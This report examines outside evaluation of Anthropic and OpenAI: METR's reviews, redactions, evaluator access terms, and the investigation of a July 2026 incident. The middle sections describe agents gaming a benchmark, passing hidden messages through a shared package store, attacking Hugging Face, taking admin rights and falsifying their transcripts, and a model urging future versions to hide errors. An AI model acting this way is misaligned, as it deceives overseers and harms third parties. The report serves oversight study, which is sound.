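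Covering four companies in one report made it easier to publish an uncomfortable finding, since no company had to answer for it alone. But customers of any one company learn less about it than they would from its private report. METR did state, however, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company described the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) as low. In February it had called the risk very low.

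METR reviewed two sections of this report on very different terms. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi summarized that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. There is no evidence yet that Anthropic changed its report or its tests in response.

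The second review dealt with automated research, and METR had far more information for it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, as part of a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

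Rodriguez describes the threshold in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. A company that crosses the threshold without noticing may be late with these protections.

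According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, so it placed itself below the threshold. METR, which also had the private version of the report, was less sure that Anthropic was below it. After reading her colleagues' longer assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed already to have been crossed, in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She was writing in November about an assessment that ran into October, so her view can't settle whether the July models had crossed it.

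Some of the disagreement may come from how hard it is to measure a twofold speed-up. A company can estimate how much slower its staff would be without AI, which nobody can observe directly, or it can compare this year's progress with last year's, but progress may have risen for other reasons. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer study behind the review, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Outsiders can't judge whether METR or Anthropic interpreted the evidence better, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

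The redactions to the pilot report were small, and METR thought they were justified. A year later, METR saw much more information but could pass on a smaller share of what had persuaded it. It still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The public therefore knows that something important is missing and has to trust METR's judgement about it.

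The review came out sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic already had newer models. It is too early to tell whether the company's conduct has changed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

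### Who picks the reviewer

Anthropic decides whether to have a review, who writes it and which chapters the reviewer gets. Its safety policy commits it to little on outside review. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes the company as promising to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive external review of its risk reports and publishing the results. Anthropic also sets the standard the reviewer applies. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to Anthropic's policy, so METR was judging the company against a threshold it had recently changed itself.

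METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so METR's agreement that the risks in two other chapters were low is not evidence about the risks in this one. The Next Web considered this chapter's disclosure the most serious in the report. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

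METR needed Anthropic's goodwill but still called the company's argument inadequate in May, and by mid-August it had more access than ever. But in all these reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and disputed only the supporting evidence and the early warning threshold. Nobody has seen how the company would treat a draft that called the risk high. For the reviews of March and October 2026, Anthropic had the right to block publication of such a draft. For the March review, METR had secured permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if none was published.

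## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judged arguments the company had written, but for the longer study behind its November review, METR built the argument itself from the company's internal data. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. Outsiders normally judge a developer's pace by the models it releases, so a company that doesn't release its best models can be progressing faster than outsiders realise.

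Sam McCandlish is a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep speeding up. That process is separate from the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, which places six METR staff inside the company, although they overlapped for two weeks.

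### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In the passages of its report that thezvi quotes, it lists what Anthropic provided, including:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount spent on running AI agents to do them
- past figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it uses for training
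- headcount, lines of code, and surveys of how much AI helped each team
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about fifteen key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding particularly sensitive ones. For the 2025 pilot review, it had interviewed one person by the time it published. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the speed-up. An outsider could hardly have interpreted the figures without such help, but it meant that METR relied on employees of the company it was assessing to explain much of the data.

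In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that METR also did not try out the unreleased models and had not asked to. It relied on Anthropic's records of the models' scores. Under the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. METR saw far more of the company than an AAL-1 auditor would, but it could not repeat Anthropic's tests on the unreleased models.

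As with its other evaluations, METR took no payment. It is funded by donations, and according to METR's *Featured Research*, free model usage from Anthropic and other developers also supports its research and engineering. The free usage gives a developer less leverage over METR than a fee would, though losing it would be inconvenient.

### How much faster, and why

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear result that a program or another model can grade. These staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that the redactions limited how METR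 could explain its more detailed estimates.

A benchmark index is the part of the case that outsiders can follow most easily. The research group Epoch AI devised the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and Anthropic has its own version. On Anthropic's version, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

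The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. A model that begins to solve the hardest tasks has advanced a little if they are only slightly harder than the ones before them, but a lot if they are much harder. With other assumptions of this kind, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean only a small speedup, with a year bringing about as much progress as thirteen months did before.

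Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Someone looking only at the released models could still claim, thezvi argues, that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, named to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Some of the most important evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from scores that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce.

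METR also warned that the index could be wrong in either direction. It measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at open-ended work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper. But automating more of the research could push the pace above METR's estimate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Its own rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

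The published evidence for the 80% is thin, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff voting by emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Brinsa gives a good reason to discount it, since an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

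METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It found no good evidence of any, but it had changed its mind several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. An evaluator who stayed for three weeks would probably have ended up with one of the earlier views, which is some support for longer engagements.

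### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic kept its broadest conclusions but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Such a table has limits, because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

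What a reader can check varies from one conclusion to the next:

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | How released models score on public benchmarks, and how far the estimate moves under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Very little | Anthropic's internal figures and METR's reading of them |
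| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | A few remarks from interviews, and polls that METR itself considers weak | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against other causes |
| No clear bottleneck will stop progress within twelve months | Whether progress does in fact continue | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said Anthropic had not disclosed exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still assessing the pros and cons. METR had already warned in its report that the public would have to rely on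 METR's judgement more than was ideal.

The roadmap argument is the better of the two. If a way of using AI doubles the speed of research, publishing it would help every competitor, including the careless ones. But a company that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would remove the same passages, and readers can't tell which motive lay behind a given cut. Neither reason rules out showing the full version to other people who can keep it secret. thezvi, who would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, suggests that Congress should ask to see everything and subpoena Anthropic for it, an idea he credits to the writer Kelsey Piper. A second evaluator or a regulator could also read it. The public would still depend on experts, but those experts would no longer be a single team invited by the company.

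Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking only for herself, raised a further objection in September, before the assessment came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that "verifying" and "auditing" are yet the right words for what evaluators do. The science of how people might lose control of AI is very young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. She thinks safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Redaction therefore does harm even when the evaluator's verdict is correct, because other researchers can't learn from how the evaluator reached it or point out a mistake.

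There are still reasons to take METR's verdict seriously. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the team seems to have changed its mind in response to the data. METR also found that Anthropic was more reassuring in public than in private. In its public August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic let it publish that criticism.

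Anthropic may have found this criticism easier to accept than most. Chan and Huamani report that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. The finding that its models are improving twice as fast as before alarms people who fear losing control of AI, but it might well please an investor. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that could only harm it, such as a serious security failure.

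### From Amodei's pledge to the October terms

On 12 September, a month into the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety measures could catch up. He also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators for its own models and safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed giving evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that.

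The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. In a later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said agreement was difficult because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its model is.

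METR's assessment is a good example of this difficulty. To estimate how soon a company might build much more powerful models, an evaluator has to find out what makes the company's research fast, which competitors would also like to know. In tests related to biological weapons, an evaluator can often publish a model's score without the questions. It is much harder to explain convincingly why a company's research has sped up without describing how the company does it.

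On 14 October METR published the terms on which it wants to work with developers. It asked them to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of its assessments, and disclosure of redactions and limits on its access. It also wants to be free to tell readers when its findings depend on redacted material, as it did in November. These terms would stop a developer from hiding that it had removed something important, but would not require the developer to restore it.

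Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company presented it as following from Amodei's pledge and from the White House Accord, in which several developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch story. This may turn out to be as useful as the computers, because Anthropic's employees may mention problems that METR's staff wouldn't have known to request documents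 about.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. The first two have little bearing on a model's capabilities, though a lawyer's memo about an incident might interest an evaluator. Architecture, the design of the model's network, can matter a good deal. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, so Anthropic's staff would see fewer signs of bad intentions in the chain of thought. METR has relied on chain-of-thought monitoring in earlier reviews, so it would need to hear about such a change even if it never saw the design.

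Anthropic has given up the right to veto what this team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. Five days after Anthropic announced this, METR published a short review of the August risk report. Anthropic had been entitled to block the review, which Jurkovic and colleagues had started before the announcement. They expected METR's future engagements to have different terms.

Anthropic can still require redactions on narrowly defined grounds, and UA.News gives the same three kinds of off-limits information as examples. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

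How much this will change depends on what the new grounds for removing information cover. In the same announcement, Anthropic lists information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. Much of what METR most wanted to publish in November was probably in this category, since McCandlish said the company did not want to reveal what was driving the speed-up. Under the older terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. If the new grounds don't cover computing power and training methods, METR should be able to show readers far more of its reasoning next time. If Anthropic stretches "model architecture" to include them, METR will be able to complain but not to publish that information.

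That right may still have some value, because Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, and a respected evaluator who objects to a redaction by name would embarrass it. But this depends on METR being willing to object. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR had a fairly high threshold for disputing deletions, and in the acceleration report it recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing or openly contesting them.

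Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company will be unable to silence the six evaluators. This is true to the extent that Anthropic has no veto over what they say. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and no law obliges it to keep this particular team.

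### Three tiers of evaluator

METR's terms don't apply to the other evaluators that Anthropic works with. The company is developing three tiers, which differ in what evaluators see and in who decides whether they publish:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
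| Third | Employee-like access to internal systems | Similar rights to the second tier |

The biggest difference in independence is between the first and second tiers. Unlike a first-tier evaluator, however much that evaluator has learned, one in the second tier can publish an unwelcome conclusion without asking permission, though it may see much less than METR does.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. This partnership is at an early stage. So far, evaluators other than METR have more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July.

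Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models, including how tests of them can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic itself decides who meets these requirements and which tier they enter, and experts told Reuters that this made them concerned about the evaluators' independence.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological security, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which METR's two reviews left out. Anthropic has kept the right to refuse publication of the review. Caution is reasonable, since a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could guard against that with a right to redact dangerous details, as it does in the higher tiers. It did let SecureBio publish a pilot review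 of the previous risk report. According to NDTV, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater freedom to publish after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason not to offend the company during this one.

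## Outside investigations and embedded assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research began working on OpenAI's premises under two separate arrangements, an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face and a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. In both, METR worked much more closely with the company than it had in June, when it tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol remotely. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the write-up of that June evaluation.

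### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of a test of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages they all used. By 11 July they were attacking Hugging Face.

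OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR study what the agents had done, along with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. After they questioned how OpenAI had put their data together and whether the data was complete, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say the broader data greatly strengthened their report.

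The investigators had about 285 transcripts on their first two visits, each a record of what one agent did and thought. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they were a poor guide to how common any behaviour was. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Brundage and colleagues would expect this kind of sampling in an AAL-2 audit, though here it covered a single incident.

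The investigators also had copies of 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free model usage worth about $400,000 and raised its usual limits so they could get through the material faster. The investigation therefore depended on OpenAI for both computing and evidence.

According to The Decoder, METR has listed what it thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident needs. The investigators at OpenAI had only some of what it listed.

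| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
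| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since the role of training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from testing explanations of the agents' behaviour by rerunning the model.

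### What the August report established

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had already worked out how to produce their flags without solving their tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never used such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

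The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. They found no case of an agent successfully altering its transcript afterwards but could not rule it out.

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding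 label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones quotes a post by Greenblatt calling the analysis agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident", and concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". That criticism is fair, but without AI the investigators could have studied only a small sample. A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's product access to its confidential transcripts. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the anecdotes, because the investigators could not check some of the anecdotes thoroughly enough against the transcripts.

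The investigators could not establish whether agents had tampered with the message board itself. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran the board, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They thought tampering unlikely but had no transcripts from that later period.

Other gaps came from the scope the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The investigation found agents cooperating in ways OpenAI had not planned for, which helps explain why, but it did not test any safeguards.

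OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version had more than 100 quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

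They also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but this is a reason to give the report's praise for OpenAI's openness less weight than its findings about the agents.

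### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

The second arrangement ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the first. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the software that OpenAI uses to watch its agents for misbehaviour. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI showed the researchers internal code and documentation and let them talk to some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. These precautions address a fear among AI companies, reported by Reuters, that evaluators might pass company secrets to rivals.

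The reviewers found several flaws in the system. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose those redactions independently. The Hugging Face report includes a statement about what OpenAI removed, but readers of the summary can't tell whether the reviewers left a point out because it was minor or because OpenAI objected to it.

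The reviewers said they had not designed the pilot to give the public a full picture of the monitoring, according to CNBC reporting cited in UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. Some secrecy about a monitor's weaknesses is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why the reviewers could not say how much OpenAI had cut. METR and Redwood Research said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

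The summary was also out of date when it appeared. The reviewers had tested the monitoring in place on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The review may well have made OpenAI safer by revealing flaws the company could repair, but it gave outsiders little basis for judging the monitoring in place by October.

### Altman's pledge

The monitoring review was not public when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He was responding to Anthropic's commitment to host such evaluators. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for both companies' plans (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

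OpenAI published its own principles later that month. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes plans for several parallel evaluations, some lasting weeks or months. They would cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the safety cases for training and deployment, and critical incidents. OpenAI and the evaluators would agree on clearly defined claims to assess, and OpenAI would give the evaluators proportionate access within the limits of law, security and intellectual property.

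This standard differs from the one Altman had promised. Under the September principles, an evaluator gets what it needs to check an agreed claim. An employee of a risk team can also come across a problem that nobody has made a claim about, by reading a colleague's message or sitting in on a meeting.

### Three dismissals

On 8 October three researchers who had worked on safety at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, publicly disputed the company's reasons for firing them the week before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real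 reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

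OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had confirmed this. METR declined to comment.

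Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not describing what the three did, but its public account is too general for outsiders to check. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess the limits. If those limits were unclear, Korbak or Balesni could have broken a rule while doing what he understood to be his job.

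The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. A research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they are likely to make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The August investigators had relied on staff to explain how OpenAI had put together their data, and a cautious employee might answer a question like that but volunteer nothing more.

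### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it calls embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as a first phase and linked it to the White House Accord, which Anthropic had also cited in October. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in the announcement.

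All four assessors can publish findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, but their terms otherwise differ a good deal. Mother Jones gives a length only for Apollo's work. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Duration | Access | Publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Agreed claims, models and periods; a special rule on staff conversations |
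| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce bad behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Not given | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run | Findings after redaction | One training run at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's alignment tests after the main stage of training leave out? | Not given | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Findings after redaction | Nothing beyond the approved material |
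| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Extent of access undefined |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed provisionally on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

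Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one stage of training rewarded a model for concealing mistakes. If Apollo finds evidence of this in the training records it has, it can report the finding. If the stage falls outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

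The rule has some merit, because a single employee may misremember or know only part of the story. It also stops OpenAI from refusing in secret. But asking for confirmation may reveal who talked, and after the October dismissals an engineer would have good reason to worry about that.

METR's assessment fills a gap left by the August investigation, which did not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR will have access to training records and will decide for itself what to look for within the selected run. That should make it easier to find problems that OpenAI hasn't thought of. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, in which METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

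Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside a model, is the least like an auditor. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps correct a model isn't well placed to give the public an independent assessment of it.

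### Employee-like access or a first phase

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks the assessors' access is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, she says that only two of the four assessors seem really able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking to employees matters because they tell outsiders what those outsiders have missed.

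Apollo's terms give it much less access to OpenAI's staff than a colleague would have. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That employee could therefore not discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI being told first. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR's staff.

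Korbak wrote that OpenAI had made clear that Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and has the final say over much of what they investigate. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so neither is neutral. But the restrictions they describe largely match those that Apollo and OpenAI have published.

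OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also argues that some questions require long work on site, while evaluators can answer others by testing a released model or reading public documents.

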